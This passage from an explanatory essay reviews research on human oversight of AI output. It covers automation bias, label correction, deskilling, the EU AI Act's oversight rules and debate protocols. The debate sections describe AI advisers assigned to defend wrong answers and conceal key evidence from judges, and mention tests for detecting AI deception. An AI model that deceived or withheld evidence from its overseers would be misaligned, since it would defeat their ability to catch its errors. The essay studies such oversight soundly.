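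In the second stage, each expert assigned the agreed topics to the paragraphs of two new transcripts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. All four experts agreed more with GPT-4 when they could see its suggestions, though for one the difference was tiny.

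Choi and colleagues report that suggestions raised the experts' speed from 96 to 225 words a minute, an increase of 133%. That figure leaves out the fourth expert, who had been interrupted and was slower with suggestions. Including that expert would reduce the increase to about 64%. The experts changed their judgements when they saw the suggestions, but as with the Seoul physicians' notes, work that stays closer to the AI's output isn't necessarily worse.

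Larger experiments also find that AI advice changes decisions. In *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 977 people screened abstracts for a systematic review, which gathers all the relevant research on a question. They included students and professionals in several countries. Some saw AI advice to include an abstract, some saw AI advice to exclude it, and some saw no AI advice. The advice strongly and consistently influenced their decisions. Journal prestige had much less influence, and its main effect was that people included irrelevant abstracts from prestigious journals.

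If bad AI advice leads a screener to include an abstract wrongly, someone will usually read the full paper later and can reject it, but if it leads her to exclude one wrongly, the review team may never look at that paper again. A wrong AI disapproval can therefore do the same kind of damage as an omission in a draft.

People are better at catching some kinds of wrong suggestions than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, with the original table on the same screen. The researchers had planted the errors, so they could measure *c* directly.

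| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Correct number, but for the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the task's rules about what counts | 31% |

Reviewers can catch the first two errors by doing little more than comparing the figure with the table, but to catch the third they have to understand what the table means. Seeing the source is apparently not enough if the reviewer doesn't know what would make a figure wrong. But only four of the seven scored tables had errors, so one unusually hard table could explain much of the drop to 31%.

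Some people had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, and Beck and colleagues present this as a sign that the extra work discouraged corrections. But this group was slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%, because it also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

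Everyone in that experiment saw suggestions, so it doesn't show how people would have done without them. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper about data for educational AI, cites research that did make this comparison and found that labels from a language model can make people less accurate when the model is wrong.

### When people correct the answer key

Researchers often score AI models against a reference dataset of human labels. Having people correct a model's labels is cheaper than having them label from scratch. But if people miss some of the model's errors, those errors enter the dataset and count as correct when the model repeats them.

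In this invented example, a researcher needs the correct topic for each of 100 paragraphs, and model A gets 70 right. If people label every paragraph correctly from scratch, A scores 70% against their labels. Suppose they correct A's labels instead, catching 18 of its 30 errors (so *c* is 60%) and spoiling no correct labels. The finished dataset then contains 12 of A's errors and agrees with A on 82 paragraphs, so A scores 82% although only 70 of its labels are correct.

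Model B is better than A and gives the correct answer for 80 paragraphs. The dataset has kept A's wrong answer for 12 paragraphs. B answers nine of these correctly and makes different mistakes from A on the other three. Its nine correct answers are marked wrong, so it scores 71%.

| How people made the dataset | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling from scratch | 70% | 80% |
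| Correcting A's labels | 82% | 71% |

The worse model now appears 11 points better. If *a* is A's true accuracy, its score on the corrected dataset is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). This rises as *c* falls, so careless reviewers make A look better. If they approved every label without reading anything, A would score 100%.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar jump in an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers scored GPT-4 using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The Llama model's score rose from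 0.44 to 0.79.

The suggestions could also have changed what researchers concluded about the community. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone based decisions about vaccines on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, which made relying on data one of the most common personal motivations in the dataset instead of the rarest.

When they had suggestions, the annotators reported learning more from the conversations, understanding the community's concerns better and feeling more confident in their answers, though they worked no faster. Each person also answered two test questions, and the failure rate was about the same with and without suggestions. Nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed on the answers to these questions, so they could reveal inattention but were too easy to show whether people understood the community any better or worse.

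Some of the increase in the models' scores may be deserved, because people who label from scratch also make mistakes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset paper on what people's words reveal about them, found that annotators labelling more than 10,000 examples had missed many labels. One missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests the speaker is vegetarian, though the model's labels included this. Annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgement.

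That procedure preserves the first judgement, as Pesapane advises for radiologists, but it may not make the final labels independent. *WhoSaidIt* used its revised labels to judge how much the original annotators had missed, and looked only at examples chosen for disagreement. If people had given in to the model in some of these cases, the comparison would exaggerate their earlier mistakes.

Scoring people against labels from the same source the AI learned from can also distort measurements of how much the AI helps them. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The X-rays came from a public collection whose labels had also been used to train the AI. When scored against that collection's labels, the students improved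 from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI. When scored against the labels of a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees, they improved from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

If the AI has learned the collection's mistakes, students gain points by repeating them and lose points by correctly disagreeing with the AI. But the experiment doesn't establish that this happened often. The panel considered 23 of the X-rays too ambiguous to classify, which left only 27 for the second comparison and made a real improvement harder to detect. The panel's members also often disagreed before settling on their answers. The safer conclusion is that the apparent benefit of AI depended on whose labels the researchers used to score the students.

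Correcting machine labels doesn't always bias a dataset much. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares labels that people gave to objects in photographs with and without a suggested answer. The suggestions had a clear effect in some datasets and little or none in KITTI, which consists of driving scenes. People presumably need less help to recognise a car than to tell two similar kitchen utensils apart. The researchers estimated the bias from a small set of labels made without suggestions, then adjusted the rest of the dataset, which removed up to about half of the bias.

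The same method would help hospitals that judge their AI by how closely its drafts match the summaries doctors finally sign. An omission that the doctors miss will appear in both texts and count as agreement, so the AI's score will rise if the doctors stop checking. To find out whether the drafts are improving, a hospital could have a few doctors write summaries from the record without seeing the AI's drafts, then compare the drafts with those summaries.

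## Skills tested after the AI is taken away

A doctor needs the skill to write a summary without a draft when she is checking the AI or the system is down. If her unaided summary is poor after a year of using drafts, she may never have learned to write a good one, as Bainbridge feared for operators who had never run a plant by hand. She may have learned and then lost the ability. Or she may still have it but make less effort, because reading several hundred entries feels like more of a chore than it used to.

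A doctor who never learned to summarize needs teaching, one who has lost the skill needs regular practice, and one who has stopped trying may need only more time or a reason to care. The summary would look equally bad in each case, so researchers need other evidence to tell the cases apart. To show that AI prevented learning, they need a comparison group that learned without it. To show a loss, they need to know how well people did before. To show reduced effort, they need some sign that people could have done better, such as questions people chose to skip.

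### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, which was new to them, with or without AI. Trio is a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of them had a GPT-4o assistant that had access to their code and would write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they explained concepts, worked out what pieces of code did and looked for errors.

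Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large (d = 0.74). The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task.

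The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
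| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking questions may not have caused the better understanding, because curious or able people may simply ask more questions. Still, the two people in the top row began with finished AI code, as a reviewer does, and understood it well. The bottom row suggests that reviewers who check a draft by asking the AI whether it is right may understand it poorly.

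The experiment may exaggerate how much a motivated trainee would lose. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as possible, which encourages people to hand the work to the AI. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later. The people without AI correctly rated their learning higher than the AI users did. The pupils in Kreijkes's study, by contrast, thought the chatbot had helped them more than taking notes had.

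### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI during about three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI during the three months after.

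Before they started using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The main objection is that these were different patients at a different time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work may have tired the doctors.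 But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so some of the increase presumably replaced screening work the centres had stopped doing.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out, because the researchers could adjust only for what they had recorded and did not know why 37% of the patients had been examined. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't make clear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random.

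The results from the days with AI give this objection some support. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues cite pooled trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the new patients had fewer adenomas to find, both later figures would be lower. The data also fit the researchers' suggestion that using AI made the endoscopists worse and that AI, when it was on, made up for part of the loss.

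The fall was also very uneven. The five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, so five people account for roughly two-thirds of the overall change. Budzyń and colleagues say regression to the mean may explain why the centres with the best initial rates fell furthest. It can't easily explain the fall in the overall average, because the researchers had not picked these endoscopists for having had an unusually good three months.

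Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost skill. They did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI, so they were not out of practice. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits. An endoscopist who gets used to waiting for marks on the screen might search less actively without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI.

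The study did not record how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to distinguish a loss of skill from reduced effort. Shorter inspections than before would point to reduced effort, but if they took as long and found less, a loss of skill would be more plausible.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, propose a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may pay less attention to spotting and more to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. That could be a good exchange while the AI is on. A patient examined without AI still bears the cost. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which is mildly reassuring about how serious that cost was, but these growths were rare. In their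 reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as generating a hypothesis and call for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

### Norwegian endoscopists after AI was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested for a lasting loss more directly. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

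| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Three of the experienced endoscopists found more polyps than before, and three found fewer. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. They suggest that any harm may disappear once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

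The two studies conflict less than their conclusions imply. The Norwegian results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a true fall among experienced endoscopists from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps under five millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones. And AI did not help its experienced endoscopists find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it.

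Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after hospitals introduced it. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain experience over three years, and their improvement could hide some harm caused by AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

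### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that looked for signs of reduced effort in 1,222 American adults. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant beside the questions. It already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more questions to do alone. Participants could skip any question, and their pay didn't depend on being right.

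In the reading-comprehension experiment, 104 people had AI for five practice questions and 97 did not. The researchers excluded those who failed an attention check or an easy first question, which left 85 people with AI and 83 without. On the final three questions, people who had used AI answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for the other group. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the other group. The researchers counted an answer within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

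Skipped questions explain roughly half of the gap. Of the questions they attempted, the AI group answered about 83% correctly and the other group 90%. Less careful reading could account for the rest of the gap. Missed practice could too, but adults are unlikely to become noticeably better readers by answering five questions.

Missed practice is a more serious rival explanation in the two experiments on fractions. People without AI worked through 11 or 12 problems themselves and saw the right solution after each mistake, so they may simply have learned more. In the first of these experiments, they got 74% of the final problems right, compared with 57% for the AI group. That gap is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed about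 a quarter of the group without AI but only 3% of the AI group.

The second fractions experiment avoided this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (77% versus 71%), and the difference in skipping (7% versus 10%) could have been due to chance.

Scores varied more with how people said they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Those who ignored the assistant got 89%, well above the group that never had one. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the three easy problems at the start didn't show it. The people who asked for hints may have differed in similar ways.

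Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a task should take, so ordinary work starts to feel slow. They did not test this, and they measured the effect only right after about ten minutes of AI use. Participants also lost nothing by giving up, whereas a doctor who skips part of a record may harm her patient. If the idea is right, after a year of editing AI drafts she could find it more burdensome to write a summary unaided, even if she can still do it just as well.

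### Better letters after practising with AI

Practising with AI can also leave people better at working without it. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Coach not crutch*, gave 2,238 adults a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter alone. Others used an AI tool that rewrote the letter according to the principles and let them edit the result. The rest did not practise. Everyone then revised a new letter without AI.

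People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38), and their advantage was just as large in another test the next day (d = 0.41). The group that practised with AI had spent slightly less time practising and typed about a quarter as much. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that people would learn more by practising alone.

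This is one of the few experiments in which people edited a draft and later did the same kind of work without one. Of those who practised with AI, 95% changed something in the AI's version. The editing apparently taught them nothing extra, since in a further experiment with 2,003 people, those who only read an AI-written example improved as much as those who could edit the AI's text.

Practising alone was a weak comparison, because people who had done it wrote no better the next day than people who had not practised at all. Lira and colleagues partly answered this objection by comparing the AI with 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience. People who had practised with AI did slightly better in the later test than people who had received an editor's revisions and comments (d = 0.20).

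The scoring may also have favoured the group that had practised with AI, because GPT-4o rated the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. Its ratings matched human ratings about as well as two people's ratings matched each other. But the differences were smaller when other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview. They chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had practised alone, and had no preference between the AI group and the editors' group.

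### Medical students with an AI note

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) describes a study that is closer to hospital work but did not test skill afterward. At Yale, 104 first-year medical students examined a simulated patient and wrote a note about the visit. Of these, 47 volunteered to revise their own note after seeing one that an AI scribe had made from a recording of the visit. Older students, who didn't know which notes involved AI, scored ten parts of each note from 0 to 100.

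The revisions had little effect on scores. The largest change was in the chief complaint, a short statement of why the patient has come, where the average score fell from 69 to 60 (p = 0.05). One such result in ten comparisons could easily be chance, but the AI notes may explain the drop. A full score required stating how long the symptoms had lasted, and only eight of the 47 AI notes did so in the chief complaint. Some students had apparently included the duration in their own note and then removed it to match the AI's shorter version.

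If so, the AI's omission spread to notes by students who had met the patient and already written down the missing fact. Reviewing the source first did not fully protect them, just as it did little for Pesapane's radiologists. Of the students, 55% agreed that the AI note left out important details, so they were not simply careless.

Nine of the 12 students with the weakest original notes improved when they revised, while eight of the 12 with the strongest got worse. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if AI neither helped weak students nor held back strong ones, and the best notes had little room to improve. About a fifth of the students thought using AI regularly might make it harder for them to learn to write a good note. The study doesn't establish whether they were right, because nobody asked them to write another note without AI.

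### Studying an example or accepting an answer

Lira's result is compatible with the others if people learn from AI only when its output shows them what they need to learn. Someone who has just heard that shorter letters are better can see that principle applied in a rewritten letter. But the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to solve it, and working code may not show why it works. Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would extend to mathematics or programming.

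How people used the AI in the other experiments fits this explanation. Programmers who asked for explanations and adults who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI, while those who took the answers did worse. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this evidence is weaker than that from a trial with about 1,000 high-school students described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). In that trial, a basic GPT-4 tutor raised students' scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. Liu and colleagues report that a version of the tutor that guided students partly avoided this harm.

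The effect of AI on skills also depends on how much people learn without it. Trio programmers found out at once when their code failed, and the fractions participants saw the correct solution after a mistake. In both cases, AI replaced practice that was teaching them something. Lira's participants had no similar way to find out what was wrong with their letters, and practising without AI hardly helped them. AI therefore gave them a good example to learn from without replacing much useful practice.

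A junior doctor may never hear what she left out of her last discharge summary, so a well-organised AI draft could teach her a lot about structure and clarity. But a finished draft doesn't show her how to read the patient's record, which includes finding a fall on day four among several hundred entries, or deciding that a sleeping pill rather than an infection caused the patient's confusion.

None of these studies tested that possibility, and most did not involve drafts at all.

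| Study | What people did with the AI | Time with the AI | Test without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Asked for code or explanations | Up to 35 minutes | A quiz straight afterwards |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Saw marks on a live image | About three months | Work on days without AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Saw marks on a live image | Usually about 100 colonoscopies or more | Work after the AI had gone |
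| Liu and colleagues | Asked for answers or hints | About ten minutes | Three questions straight afterwards |
| Lira and colleagues | Edited or read a rewritten letter | A few minutes | New letters the same day and the next |
| Talwalkar | Revised their own note using the AI's | One note | None |

Only the endoscopy studies followed experts, and they concern spotting growths on a screen, not reading a source and writing about it. Of the two in the table, the Norwegian study is the better test of skill decay because its endoscopists spent a period working only with AI. The first and last phases were about ten months apart on average for the experienced endoscopists, whereas a doctor who edits drafts for five years will go much longer without unaided work.

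van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular periods with the AI switched off, so that doctors keep their unaided skills, and to record performance with and without AI separately. For discharge summaries, a hospital would have to start before the drafts arrive, by scoring a few summaries that each doctor writes alone from the record. Repeating this every year would show whether experienced doctors were getting worse. For trainees who have always had drafts there would be no earlier score, so the hospital would have to compare them with trainees who had learned without AI.

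## What this means for human oversight of AI

A person who oversees an AI system has to notice when it is wrong. Radiologists, translators and doctors have missed many errors even with the source in front of them, so requiring a person to check the output does not by itself ensure that the person will notice errors. An overseer's chance of noticing an error depends partly on what she knows about the case, and some researchers have designed checks for people who know almost nothing about it.

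### What Article 14 and the AI laboratories assume

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but it has not yet taken effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

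Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a system must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it.

All five concern the AI system, and none explicitly concerns the case. A doctor could know that the software tends to drop details, know about automation bias and have full authority to reject a summary, yet still not know that her patient fell on day four. The article could be read more strictly, because it also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a doctor can't check a summary against a record she can't open. But it requires only that she be able to check, so a doctor who could open the record and never does might still satisfy it.

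Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In the autocomplete experiments, warning writers that the assistant was biased did not reduce its influence on them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital's limit of three minutes per summary is part of that context, regardless of the provider's instructions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover effective oversight. An obvious measure is the share of errors that overseers catch (*c*), but Article 14 sets no minimum for it.

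The article comes closest to requiring reviewers to know the case in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but neither has to form a view before seeing the system's answer. The rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under the law.

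AI laboratories depend on human reviewers too, because models now write most of their code. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item about Anthropic's amended stock-market filing, reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder gives a figure of eight times for the second quarter, so either output grew very fast or the two figures cover different code.

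The volume of code is a crude measure, since a model may write longer code than a person would. Still, an engineer who spent an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much with the same care. Automated tests and other AI systems presumably do much of the checking. Code is easier to check than a discharge summary in that people can run it, but a test finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for. Reviewers may also get worse at finding errors themselves, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers did when they used AI to learn.

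Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so people relied partly on AI to measure how much work they had handed over to it.

### Judging a book from summaries of summaries

OpenAI researchers faced an early version of this problem when they trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and having people read each one would have made the training data over 50 times as expensive. Instead, software cut each book into short sections. The model summarised every section, then summarised batches of those summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book.

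People trained the model by comparing two candidate outputs from the same step and choosing the better one. They judged the outputs only against the model's full input at that step, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a set of summaries, usually written by AI, at every higher level. People working at the higher levels therefore couldn't tell if a lower summary had left something out.

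Wu and colleagues tested the results on 40 popular books from 2020, an expensive check in which two people read each book, wrote their own summary and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, but its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones on average. Scores for whole books were also significantly lower than scores for any of the individual steps, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. If each level kept 90% of what mattered, three levels would keep only 73%. Anyone who checked only the steps would have overestimated the quality of the final summaries.

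Some errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. He wants a dance, as the rest of the chapter makes clear, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A person who saw only that passage could easily have agreed with the summary. Wu and colleagues also worried about losing themes that build up through small details, none important enough for a chapter summary. A hospital summary could similarly leave out that a patient becomes slightly more confused every evening.

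Current models can take in a whole book at once, so they no longer need it split into pieces, but a person without time to read the book may still need this. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but did not address whether the AI was acting deceptively. This explanation is plausible because someone who sees one piece at a time will struggle to notice a pattern that runs across the pieces. The experiment used only 191 questions across all subjects, so the 25-point gain is very uncertain.

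### Debates about a story the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters who knew a science-fiction story argued for opposite answers to a hard question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge saw both answers but could not read the story. The debaters could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser who knew the story and had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

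*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with AI debaters and human judges. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| What the judge had | Human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | Not tested | 60% |
| A single adviser | 74% | 78% |
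| Two debaters | 84% | 88% |
| The whole story (estimated) | 92.5% | At least 89% |

Neither team had judges read the stories, so both had to estimate how accurately informed readers would answer. Khan and colleagues based their estimate on people who had answered the questions for the original dataset, and Michael and colleagues based theirs on how often the debaters doubted the official answer. Debate apparently brought judges fairly close to the accuracy of informed readers, but the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

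Judges in the human debates saw an average of only 3.5% of the story. They could manage without the rest because both debaters had read it and each had a reason to expose the other. A judge with a single adviser had to work out alone what the adviser might be hiding. In 52% of the wrong verdicts reached with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

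If one AI system drafts the doctor's discharge summary, a second system that has also read the record could help her in the same way by criticising the draft. If the critic quotes a nurse's entry about a fall on day four, the doctor has to look up that entry and decide whether it belongs in the summary. She can do this without knowing the several hundred other entries.

In a debate, the judge therefore doesn't need to know the source, but other conditions have to be met. At least one debater has to find the error and have an incentive to expose it, the quotations have to be genuine, and lying has to be harder than refuting a lie. The judge also has to decide the narrow point in dispute correctly.

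Mathematical work on debate defines the judge's role explicitly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an oracle, a function that answers each question yes or no, and looks for ways to solve large problems by asking it few questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much oversight is needed by the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. This work can show how little a person might need to read, but not that she will judge that part well.

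In 38% of the wrong verdicts in the human debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

The comparison also put the single adviser at a disadvantage because, unlike a real drafting system, it was told to defend the wrong answer half the time. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4, which was bad at arguing for wrong answers, judges did about as well with one adviser (80%) as with two debaters (78%).

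Later experiments had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about ten little-known developments in science and technology before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by about nine points, which could also be due to chance, given 507 judgements spread over five experiments. The debate group's final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

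Debate may be more useful for keeping judges who are already right from changing their minds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, 8.6% changed a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after hearing a single adviser. Pesapane's radiologists abandoned correct judgements after seeing a single AI rating, and an opposing argument might have made some of them hesitate.

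A single AI critique may help reviewers about as much as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems, with and without an AI critic. The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A hospital could test whether both conditions hold for its own critic and doctors, though doctors may not respond to criticism as AI judges do.

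A judge who reaches the correct verdict still knows very little of the story. A doctor who settles a dispute about one entry in a patient's record may sign an accurate summary and still be unable to answer questions from the patient's daughter.

### When editing produces the better text

If only the quality of the text matters, a hospital can choose between having doctors edit AI drafts and having them write summaries themselves by comparing how many errors remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system drafts 1,000 summaries and 100 contain a serious error. Doctors who read the record first catch 70 of these errors and leave 30. Doctors who start with the draft catch 40 and leave 60. If doctors wrote all 1,000 summaries unaided, 80 would contain a serious error.

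Let *e* be the share of drafts with a serious error, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *h* the share of unaided summaries with a serious error. If reviewers add no errors of their own, a share *e*(1 − *c*) of the edited summaries will still be wrong. Editing therefore gives the better text when

*e*(1 − *c*) < *h*.

Equivalently, *c* must be greater than 1 − *h*/*e*. In the example, 1 − 8/10 is 0.2, so reviewers need to catch more than 20% of the errors. The table shows how the result changes with draft quality, using the same invented catch rates.

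| Drafts with a serious error, out of 1,000 | Left after source-first review | Left after draft-first review | Left if doctors sign unread | Errors in unaided summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| 200 | 60 | 120 | 200 | 80 |

With the best drafts, even signing everything unread beats writing. With the worst, only source-first review does.

The 70% and 40% figures favor source-first review more than the evidence justifies, since seeing the source first made almost no difference for the radiologists in Pesapane's study or the students in Volkart's. If both groups of doctors caught 40% of the errors, those who read the record first would still be better informed, but their summaries would be no more accurate.

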